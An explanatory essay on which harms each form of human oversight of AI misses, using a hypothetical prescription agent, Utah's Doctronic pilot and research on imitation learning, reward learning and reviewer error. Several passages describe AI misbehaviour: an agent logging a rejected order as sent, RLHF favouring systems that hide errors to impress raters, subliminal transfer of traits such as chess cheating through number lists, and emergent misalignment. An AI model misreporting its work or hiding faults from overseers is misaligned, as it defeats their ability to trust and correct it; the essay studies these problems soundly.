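# Which harms each form of human oversight of AI fails to see

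## What does each form of human oversight let a person see?

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, describes oversight as an activity that aims to reduce risk and usually takes place while the system runs. One of the report's conditions for success is "epistemic access", which means that the person overseeing the system must be able to get the relevant facts. Skill, authority and good intentions do not make up for missing facts.

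Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that someone oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use and be able to stop them or override their output. Human judgement also enters AI systems before use, through the examples and ratings that developers use in training, and after use, when someone checks the results. In all, there are five main routes for human judgement, or oversight channels: demonstration, correction, pairwise approval, action veto and outcome audit. The overseer is the person who provides the judgement in a channel, whether she rates chatbot answers, signs off prescriptions or audits a company's records.

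### A clinic that automates its repeat prescriptions

Suppose a clinic gives its repeat prescriptions to an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step jobs on its own. The agent reads each request, looks up the patient's medicines, places the order with a pharmacy and writes a line in the clinic's log. It could do harm in at least five ways. It could send a patient the wrong drug this afternoon. It could renew someone's sleeping tablets correctly and on schedule for six months, by which time he cannot stop taking them. It could make patients who need an interpreter wait a few hours longer than everyone else. It could log an order as sent when the pharmacy had rejected it. Or it could never ring the patient whose new tablets call for a check after a fortnight.

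Utah has run something close to this since January 2026, when it waived some of its rules so that a company called Doctronic could test automated prescription renewals. A chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medicines and medical history, and checks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It then renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. The test covers about 190 medicines and a renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Of 2,317 requests between January and September, the AI completed fewer than 600. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) reports three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

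### The five channels

In demonstration, a person does the task and the system learns to imitate the record. For example, a nurse processes two thousand renewals while software records her screen, and developers train an agent on the recording. She sees her patients and her own work, but not the agent, which does not exist yet. If she holds back a man's order because he looks unwell in the waiting room, the recording shows the held order but not her reason for holding it.

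In correction, a person edits something the system has produced. For example, an AI agent drafts an order for 90 tablets and a nurse changes it to 30. The developers record the difference between the draft and the final version, and they treat everything the nurse left unchanged as correct, including lines she never read.

In pairwise approval, a person chooses the better of two outputs. For example, the agent writes two messages telling a patient about a delay, and the nurse picks the clearer one. The simplest record of her choice is a single letter, A or B, which doesn't show why she chose it or whether she thought both messages were poor.

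With an action veto, a doctor sees each proposed order before it goes out and can refuse it. Some systems hold the order until the doctor approves it. Others send it unless somebody objects, so the record is the same whether the doctor was satisfied or absent. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use a route planner to show how little a bare veto lets a person contribute. A driver given one route can only take it or ignore it. If the planner offers several, she makes the final choice, and if it repeatedly prompts her for when she is travelling and what she needs to bring, she shapes the whole calculation. They argue that more involvement gives a person more chances to catch a problem before the final output but makes the process less predictable.

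An outcome audit looks for problems after they have happened. The clinic's manager reviews three months of orders, complaints and hospital admissions, but she sees only what someone thought to measure.

| Channel | What the overseer sees | When | What enters the record | What silence counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The task and her own work | Before the system acts | Her actions, and the inputs the recording captures | A step she never took counts as unnecessary |
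| Correction | The system's draft or movement | During the work or just after | The change she made | Approval of everything unchanged |
| Pairwise approval | Two outputs | Usually soon after the system produces them | Which one she preferred | No evidence at all about flaws that both share |
| Action veto | A proposed action and some context | Just before the action | Approval or refusal | Consent or a block, depending on the design |
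| Outcome audit | Results that someone has measured | Weeks to years later | Findings and incident counts | Evidence that nothing went wrong |

The Utah pilot moves from one form of oversight towards another. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a physician approves every renewal in Phase One before it reaches a pharmacy. In Phase Two, a physician reviews each prescription soon after it goes out, and in Phase Three physicians check random samples. Reviewing later limits what the physician can prevent, but she sees the same information as before unless somebody also finds out how the patient fared.

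About three months into the pilot, the state's regulators treated the lack of incident reports as some evidence of safety. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and that most outcome measures would wait for later phases. Three months without a report is reasonable evidence about whether patients were getting the wrong drugs, but almost none about harms that take six months to develop.

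Agreement between doctors and the system has a similar limit. Doctronic reports 97 per cent agreement, though Nonalgorithmic also counts 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. For a second pilot, which covers psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98 per cent agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent over the next 1,000. These figures can reveal mistakes that a doctor can recognise from the file, but if the doctor and the system work from the same incomplete file, they can agree and both be wrong about the patient.

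### Blind spots, noise and lapses

The pharmacy database records what pharmacies have dispensed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it can lack information that a full medical record may contain, such as kidney and liver tests, blood-pressure trends, new diagnoses, a pregnancy, or a hospital note that a doctor has stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active at the pharmacy.

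Suppose two patients have collected metformin, a diabetes drug, on the same dates for two years and give the chatbot the same answers. One has healthy kidneys. The other's kidneys are failing, which affects whether metformin is safe for her, but she doesn't know it. Even an excellent doctor who reviews only the dispensing record and the answers will treat the two patients alike.

A form of oversight has a blind spot for a harm when two situations, x and x′, differ only in that harm and F(x) = F(x′), where F(x) gives the probability of each response an overseer might give in situation x. Every piece of feedback is then equally likely in both situations, so by Bayes' rule no amount of feedback changes the odds between them.

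Noise is different because it averages out over many reviews, provided the errors are independent of one another. Suppose a doctor refuses 30 per cent of wrong doses and, through slips, 5 per cent of correct ones. A single response from her means little, but 200 wrong orders will draw about 60 refusals and 200 correct ones about 10. If a harm raises the refusal rate only from 5.0 to 5.1 per cent, detecting the difference by ordinary statistical standards takes roughly 750,000 reviews with the harm and as many without it. A clinic will never have that many, so in practice the doctor is as good as blind to that harm.

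Lapses of attention are harder to tell apart from blind spots, because a doctor who approves everything unread also responds identically to both metformin patients. Her feedback alone does not show which problem she has, but giving her more time, a clearer screen, or fewer requests might, since attention tends to fall over a long run of requests (approval fatigue). These changes can affect what she does about a warning on the page, but they cannot help with a kidney test stored in another hospital's computer.

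The Utah office defends its pilot by arguing that ordinary renewals often rest on little information too, since covering clinicians commonly approve refills from a queue with little individual review of recent tests. The argument has some merit as a comparison of risk, though the office concedes that a patient's history matters most in chronic illness, which is what the pilot covers. The remedies still differ, because more time would help a hurried clinician who can open the record but not a reviewer who needs to be given it. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, without requiring either.

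Automatic referral does not solve the problem. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, explain that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In early data that TechTarget reported, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

Oversight can also have a blind spot when the overseer sees everything, because the form of feedback may not let her express what she saw. Pairwise approval is the clearest example, and it matters well beyond clinics because developers use it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

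The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers begin with a model that can already produce text and ask people to compare pairs of its answers. They then fit a reward model, usually a second neural network, which gives each answer a score. The fitting adjusts the scores until the gap between any two predicts which answer people choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

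The number β measures how consistently people pick the better answer. When β is 1, people choose A about 88 per cent of the time if it scores 2 points higher than B, and half the time if the scores are equal. In the last step, the original model is trained further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model thus replaces the raters for a vast number of answers that no person reads. Its information about human wishes comes either from the comparisons or from the network's extrapolation beyond them.

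Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many other kinds of feedback fit the same mould. Their account needs two ingredients: the set of options the person chose from, and a "grounding function", which translates each option into a behaviour of the robot. The person picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where r(c) is the value, to her, of the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. A comparison has two options. A demonstration has as many as there are ways of doing the task. For a physical correction, the options are all the nudges she could have given the robot's arm. The off switch, a close relative of the veto, has two: switch the robot off, so that it stays where it is, or do nothing, so that it carries on as planned. On this reading, doing nothing is a choice in favour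 of the plan.

The formula also shows why the set of options limits what anyone can learn from a person's choice. Suppose every option carries the same harm, which lowers its value by h. Every term in the numerator and denominator is then multiplied by exp(−βh), which cancels, so the choice probabilities are the same whether h is zero or very large. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. When a person prefers the path round the rug to the path over it, the robot learns to avoid the rug but learns nothing about whether reaching the goal matters, because both paths get there. Their example of a correction has the same gap. A demonstration gives some evidence that the goal matters, because the person could have walked somewhere else. In the clinic, a nurse who chooses between two draft messages cannot convey that she wants a follow-up call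 if neither draft arranges one.

The advantage of demonstrations depends on a guess about which alternatives the person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. For example, if a nurse made no follow-up calls because the clinic had no free telephone line, a learner built on the assumption that she could have called will infer that she thinks calls are worthless. Their catalogue does not include outcome audits. The closest entry is reward and punishment, where a person rates finished behaviour as better or worse than she expected.

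Other theoretical work confirms that this problem remains even with infinite data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions, which are numerical statements of what someone wants, often fit the same demonstrations or comparisons equally well. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example from tasks that end when the system succeeds or fails, where adding a constant to every reward can change which plan is best. The best plan is to finish quickly if each step loses a point, but it may be to linger if each step gains one. Yet the standard model of preferences assigns the same probabilities to choices between clips of equal length in both cases. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse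 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that all the reward functions that fit the data may lead to the same outcome. For example, an agent that has learned nothing about injections does no damage through that ignorance if it never handles them.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) combine the two sources of blindness by modelling a rater who sees only part of what happened and chooses according to what she believes about the rest. They call a set of values "feedback-compatible" if it would produce exactly the same choice probabilities as the true one. Without further assumptions, no learning method can tell the two apart. In their example, a software assistant can suppress error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed them, so the ratings determine only an average value for the two cases. The same problem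 arises with the clinic's rejected order, which was logged as sent. They also prove that, under stated conditions, training on such ratings favours systems that make their results look better than they are or waste effort trying to impress the rater.

### Kinds of harm

Whether a form of oversight misses a harm depends largely on when the harm arrives, how widely it spreads and whom it reaches. Delayed harm, such as dependence on sleeping tablets, appears only after the overseer has given her judgement. But any doctor knows that such tablets can be addictive, and she may refuse the sixth renewal for that reason. Delay produces a blind spot when nothing she can see at the time is associated with the later harm. Utah's pilot excludes controlled and addictive drugs, so it does not rely on anyone to notice the risk of dependence.

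Unobserved harm, such as the rejected order, has already happened, but the overseer does not see it. It is easy to confuse with delayed harm, which needs a different fix. A better display could show the pharmacy's rejection, but it could at most forecast a dependence that has not developed yet.

The interpreter patients suffer a diffuse harm, one spread so thinly over people or cases that no single case looks bad. A wait of a few extra hours does not stand out in any one file. The missing telephone call is a harm of omission, which comes from something the system did not do, so a log of actions does not record it.

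A rare harm will probably not appear in the record. Under Utah's plan for Doctronic, physicians review 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out and another 1,000 afterwards. If a harm occurs in one renewal in 10,000, the chance that those 1,250 include at least one case is about 12 per cent. Enough reviews would find it, so this is not strictly a blind spot. Oversight can also miss harm to third parties, who are neither overseers nor users. When an agent's muddled orders keep a pharmacist on the phone all morning, her other customers have to wait, but nobody asks them to rate the agent.

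One harm can be several of these at once. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) described such a case in its April letter, in which 11 of its 14 members urged the state to suspend the pilot. It wrote that patients who keep refilling without assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". Suppose a woman's kidneys begin to fail in March and a hospital test shows it in April. The clinic's agent renews her tablets in May without a call, and she falls ill in July. The harm is one of omission, because a call might have revealed the test result. It is unobserved, because the result already existed in May, and delayed, because the illness came after the last approval. The doctor who approved the May order would have needed the April result to prevent the harm. An auditor reviewing the records in June would have found that the renewal arrived on time.

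## What harms do demonstrations leave out?

A system that learns from demonstrations starts with a log. In the clinic, each row pairs what was on the nurse's screen with what she did next. Developers have a model predict her action from the screen, then adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make her actual action more probable. They repeat this many times over the whole log, then test the model on rows they held back. If it predicts those well, they connect it to the ordering system, and its predictions become orders. Researchers call this method behaviour cloning. Developers use a version of it for chatbots. People write good answers to sample questions, and developers train an existing model to make each successive word of those answers more probable. This further training on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning.

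An agent trained on a log of a nurse's work treats whatever she did as the right answer, and it learns only from the situations she got into. If she is careful and has never ordered the same drug twice for one patient, the log doesn't show how to cancel a duplicate order. It also shows little about what she decided against, because an unsent order looks much the same whether she spotted a dangerous interaction or left it to go to lunch. The log leaves out work done outside the system it records, too. If a colleague calls patients from her own phone two weeks after they start new tablets, the agent won't make those calls.

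Some developers leave out even more by discarding failed attempts. *LLM4Cov* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that this gives easy cases too much weight, and that AI agents do better when developers keep parts of the failures.

### Small errors that compound

An imitator that is nearly always right can still fail badly, because its mistakes take it into situations the demonstrator never faced. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of this can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert on a share e of steps when developers test it in the expert's own situations. Then:

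learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + e × T²

With an error rate of e = 0.01 over T = 100 steps, the extra cost can reach 0.01 × 100² = 100. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be 0.01 × 100 = 1. The total cost of 100 steps cannot exceed 100, so the bound does not rule out failure at every step, even for a system that agrees with the expert 99 per cent of the time.

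Suppose the agent always gets the first step of a renewal wrong but would get the other 99 right. It scores 99 per cent on the nurse's log. In use, its first step brings up an error screen that she never saw, and it never recovers. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it. A less extreme agent, with a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step and no ability to recover, would get about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average.

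Later theory is more encouraging for some systems and less so for others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's need grow only in proportion to T if the expert acts predictably and the model can represent what the expert does, uses the same rule at every step, and is trained with log loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to the expert's action. But for continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that naturally damp disturbances. Their result applies to simple, smooth imitators. More varied demonstrations or planning several actions at a time can avoid the problem.

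Language-model agents also drift from the experts they learn to imitate. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that the gap between the histories coding agents built up and those of the expert widened as a task went on.

More recordings of the same careful nurse will lower e but add almost no examples of the error screen. The best-known remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the expert labels the situations the learner gets into. This makes it closer to correction than to demonstration.

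### Copying the wrong cue

In causal confusion, a learner relies on a cue that accompanied the right action but did not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a neural network that learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the driver's braking very well from the light. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car does not stop for a pedestrian. A network that never sees the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information.

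Researchers reproduced the problem in standard test tasks, including three Atari games, by letting the learner see the demonstrator's previous action. Learners with this cue needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as learners without it, or never did. In Pong, the learner with the cue was better at predicting the demonstrator's actions in demonstrations it had not trained on, but it played worse.

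De Haan's team found the same pattern in driving experiments that Wang and colleagues had run in a near-photorealistic video game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-back driving data better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and had roughly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, with a wide spread). A developer who used the ordinary check, comparing the two networks on held-back demonstrations, would have picked the worse driver.

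The same thing can happen with the unwell man whose order the nurse held back. The log does not record how he looked, but it may record that he came to the desk instead of ordering online, so the agent could learn to hold the orders of people who come to the desk. More rows help only if some of them separate coming to the desk from looking unwell, for example rows where she sent the orders of healthy people at the desk. If none do, this is a blind spot in the strict sense.

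De Haan and colleagues got round this by going beyond the log, either trying out policies that relied on different cues or asking the expert what to do where those policies disagreed. No general fix has followed. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem a "standing hazard" of imitation learning and lists recent cases from robotics, including robots that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. The robot ignores the instruction whatever the explanation, though some researchers attribute such failures to unfamiliar situations rather than to mistaken causes.

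### When the demonstrator knows more than the model

Suppose a doctor writes sample answers for a clinic's chatbot, and one of them gives the correct maximum dose of a rare drug. If the model has not already learned that dose, training on the answer still pushes it to produce the figure. The model may learn the fact, but it may also learn to state precise doses whether or not it has any grounds for them.

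*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested a model on factual questions it had to answer from memory, and varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to it. The model learned these examples much more slowly than ones that fitted its existing knowledge. But as it learned them, its tendency to make false statements rose linearly.

Later work suggests how this happens. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding by Kang and colleagues that when fine-tuned models cannot answer a question, they imitate the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in training. Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

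If Kang's account is right, the doctor could write "I don't know" wherever the model lacks the fact, and it might learn to admit ignorance instead. But she would need to know which facts it lacks, and she can't learn that from her own text. A person checking her sample answers would find them all correct. The same answers would not do this damage to a model that already knew the facts.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

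The demonstrator is often another AI, which leaves people to check its output before training. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which that check fails, and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else, then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. The student may then answer "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

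Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher model that favoured wolves, and the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. They regard the effect as fragile. It appeared under LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. When the standing instruction at the top of the conversation was different in testing from the one used in training, the share fell from 50.4 to below 20 per cent.

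Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. Training on those numbers shifts the student's activity in much the same direction, so the student comes to love cats too. The same preference would affect a different model's numbers differently, so the trait rarely passes between unrelated models. By the same reasoning, numbers written by a human cat-lover should be harmless.

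Follow-up studies show that a teacher model can pass on more than a preference for certain animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher towards cheating at chess, for instance by overwriting the board. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. These students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for other numbers it might have written, so they received more information than the lists themselves contained. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher prone to harmful answers passes on this tendency even when the student writes all the training text and the teacher only scores it.

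A student model does not always learn its teacher's trait intact. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. Those students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 per cent of answers, almost as often as the students of a cat-loving teacher (42 per cent) and far more often than the original model (8 per cent). They had learned the topic but mostly not the attitude. When the topic was the colour crimson, students did learn the attitude.

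A person inspecting the data would have seen lists of numbers, and reading them more carefully would probably not have helped. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave a language model examples from such data and had it search for the teacher's hidden instruction. The model named the right animal in none of 20 attempts. Their method, which uses the original model's internals to find the instruction that best explains the numbers, succeeded in 18 of 20.

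The signal lies partly in how often each number appears. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with random draws that kept only these frequencies, and 40 to 92 per cent of the effect survived. Someone counting the numbers might notice that some were too common, but the counts would not show any link to wolves. People who read the data miss this link, but other methods can detect it.

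### Flawed code and unrelated misconduct

Visible faults in demonstrations can also have effects that nobody would predict from reading the demonstrations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that the user didn't ask for and isn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

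How often emergent misalignment appears depends heavily on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study found a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions its researchers had picked for interesting behaviour, but 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four models tested. The two results are compatible, since the two open models among those four also had more than 200 billion weights. The rates are only rough measures, because two models with the same rate may misbehave in entirely different ways (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

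Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned to write the flawed code before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the misbehaviour and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned of the task. This makes the problem look more manageable, as long as developers test for such misbehaviour during training.

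Testing is harder when the bad examples are a minority, as they would be if they had slipped in accidentally. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard test questions. When the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3 per cent. In another experiment, they mixed poisonous fish recipes with harmless recipes for other dishes. The model sometimes behaved badly when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but behaved well when the user was bored on a road trip.

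A security engineer reading the training data would have recognised the flaws. Even if only 5 per cent of the rows were bad, a random sample of 50 would have about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. A reviewer without security training would have seen code that looked normal. Neither would have found a row that praised a dictator or recommended a dangerous drug, so the engineer could reasonably have concluded that the worst outcome would be more insecure code.

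The reason for an action can also change what a model learns from it. Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later found it in GPT-4.1 after the same training, but only with test questions that resembled the training examples. A reviewer who checked the code but not the conversation around it would miss the user's reason.

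### Faults the demonstrator does not notice

The insecure code was deliberately bad, but demonstrators also do harm without noticing it, and a learner that imitates them copies this harm as correct behaviour. Ross and Bagnell's formula accounts for this by including the expert's own cost, which remains however small e becomes. If e is zero, the learner does exactly as much harm as the expert. Foster and colleagues likewise say that the expert's behaviour "is not assumed to be optimal".

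Suppose the nurse leaves requests from patients who need an interpreter until the end of her shift. She has never thought of this as a choice. Every order in her log has the right drug and the right dose, and the agent learns to process orders in the same sequence she did. It also does well on the rows the developers held back for testing, because those contain the same habit. Recording five more nurses would help if some worked differently, but everyone in the clinic may have picked up the habit from the same supervisor.

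The agent may then spread the habit further than she could, because it handles every request, not just those on her shift. Later recordings may be no better, especially if the nurses get out of practice once the agent does most of the work.

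## What harms do corrections miss?

The nurse's recordings could not help the agent with an error screen she had never seen. A person watching the agent can help, because she sees where it goes wrong and can show what it should have done. Correction takes three main forms. In an edit, a person changes the system's output, as when a nurse cuts an order from 90 tablets to 30. In a takeover, a person takes control while the system is acting, as when a driver brakes because the car's software has not. A person can also physically redirect a robot, for instance by pushing its arm down towards a table, and the robot then carries on with the task.

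A correction, unlike a choice between two drafts, can add something the system left out, such as a follow-up call. But the nurse has to think of the call herself, because the page contains no error to prompt her.

### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to address small errors that compound. First, an expert does the task, and developers train a learner on a record of this. Then the learner does the task, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation the learner reached. Developers add her answers to the original record, retrain on everything and repeat. After several rounds, they keep the version that does best in testing.

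The gain comes from measuring mistakes in the right place. Suppose the learner departs from the expert on a share e of steps in the situations it gets into itself, rather than in the expert's. Then:

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + u × e × T

Here T is the number of steps, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If u is 1, an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps adds at most 1 to the cost, compared with up to 100 for plain imitation. But if one mistake can ruin every later step, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

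Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A learner trained only on a human expert's laps kept falling off no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each. In a Super Mario game, a learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its play included no examples of getting unstuck until DAgger supplied them.

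Like plain imitation, DAgger preserves the expert's own faults, such as the nurse's habit of leaving patients who need interpreters until last. It also takes a lot of work, because she has to give an answer for every situation the learner reaches. Letting her speak up only when she sees something wrong takes much less work, but then developers have to decide how to interpret her silence.

### Silence as assent

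Many systems treat the absence of a correction as approval, or at least as weak evidence of it. According to *MILE* (2025), several earlier methods for training robots learn from periods when a person chose not to intervene, and use rules of thumb to weight those periods. None of them models why the person held back. *MILE* proposes such a model, but a model of the person's choices can't reveal a harm that didn't affect those choices.

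Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 orders, of which 100 are harmful, and reviewers correct 60 of those. They leave 940 orders untouched, including 40 harmful ones, so about 4.3 per cent of the orders they appear to have approved are harmful (40 / 940). If the harm is instead delayed, such as a side effect that nobody has yet linked to the drug that caused it, reviewers correct none of the 100, and the harmful share of the untouched orders stays at 10 per cent.

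The effect of retraining depends on which 40 orders the reviewers missed. If they had a 60 per cent chance of catching any harmful order, similar orders appear in the record both corrected and uncorrected, and a model can learn that the correction is more common. If they caught every wrong dose but never a missing blood test, retraining might eliminate the wrong doses and leave the missing tests unchanged. The correction rate would then fall from 6 per cent to zero, and a manager might conclude that the agent had become safe, although 4 per cent of its orders would still be harmful.

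### How many planted errors do people catch?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how well people check an AI's suggestions. They recruited 2,784 participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and asked them to check greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and the AI's value for a company's emissions in a given year and category, which participants marked as correct or incorrect.

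In fact, the researchers had chosen the values themselves and planted errors like those that language models had made in earlier work. This made the study a seeded test, which measures how often overseers catch planted errors. Everyone saw the same ten tables. The suggestions for the first three were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. Only the other seven counted towards the results, and four of those contained an error.

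Participants judged about two-thirds of the seven suggestions correctly, when tossing a coin would have got half of them right. How often they missed an error depended heavily on its type:

| Planted error | Caught | Missed | Share of untouched values that would be wrong if a tenth of all suggestions had this error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A garbled value, such as one with two digits confused | 82% | 18% | 2.0% |
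| A real value from the wrong year or category | About 77% | About 23% | 2.5% |
| A value that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% | 69% | 7.1% |

The last column applies the arithmetic of silence to the catch rates that Beck and colleagues found. It assumes that nobody changes a correct value, but in practice people do. On a table from BlackBerry, 79 per cent of participants rejected a correct value, because seeing that it was correct required knowing about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

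The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, so the reviewers could have caught the errors that broke them. An accountant would probably have caught more. But the reviewers were worst at finding errors that required understanding rather than careful reading, so a developer who saw only their corrections would conclude that such errors were rare.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether effort discourages correction. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. As predicted, they corrected less, so they missed more errors but also made fewer needless changes. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics. Accuracy is a poor guide here because it gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, whereas in a clinic it is much worse for a nurse to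 let a dangerous dose through than to query a correct one.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a seemingly unrelated survey about AI and automation. Those more favourable to AI accepted more wrong values. The sceptics made more needless corrections but were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, and something else about the sceptics may explain it, since attitudes can't be assigned at random.

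Two of the study's hypotheses were not supported. Participants who began with three wrong suggestions were no more alert afterwards than those who began with three right ones. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference either, though it may have been too small or too hard to win. No group worked without suggestions, so the results don't show how many errors people missed because they trusted the AI rather than because the task was hard.

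Professionals also miss errors, even when they are told which answers are correct. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some exercises and 2 for others. The researchers attributed the mark at random to a colleague or an AI grader.

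When the original mark was too harsh, teachers' corrected marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the original, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. In the study's regression, the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the original mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. So the AI label did most harm to students whom the grader had already treated unfairly. The teachers could have prevented this by paying more attention, because they had all the facts.

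### Taking over in time

A person who takes over from a moving system has to notice the danger in time to act. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 ordinary drivers supervising cars that controlled their own speed and steering. It examined 6,206 in which the driver was not simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light.

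In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the software switched off. The danger often increased after the driver stepped in. Wang and Zhou measured this danger by time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 78.5 per cent of the 2,031 cases, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Braking takes time to work, so even a driver who responds to a visible danger may have little room to spare.

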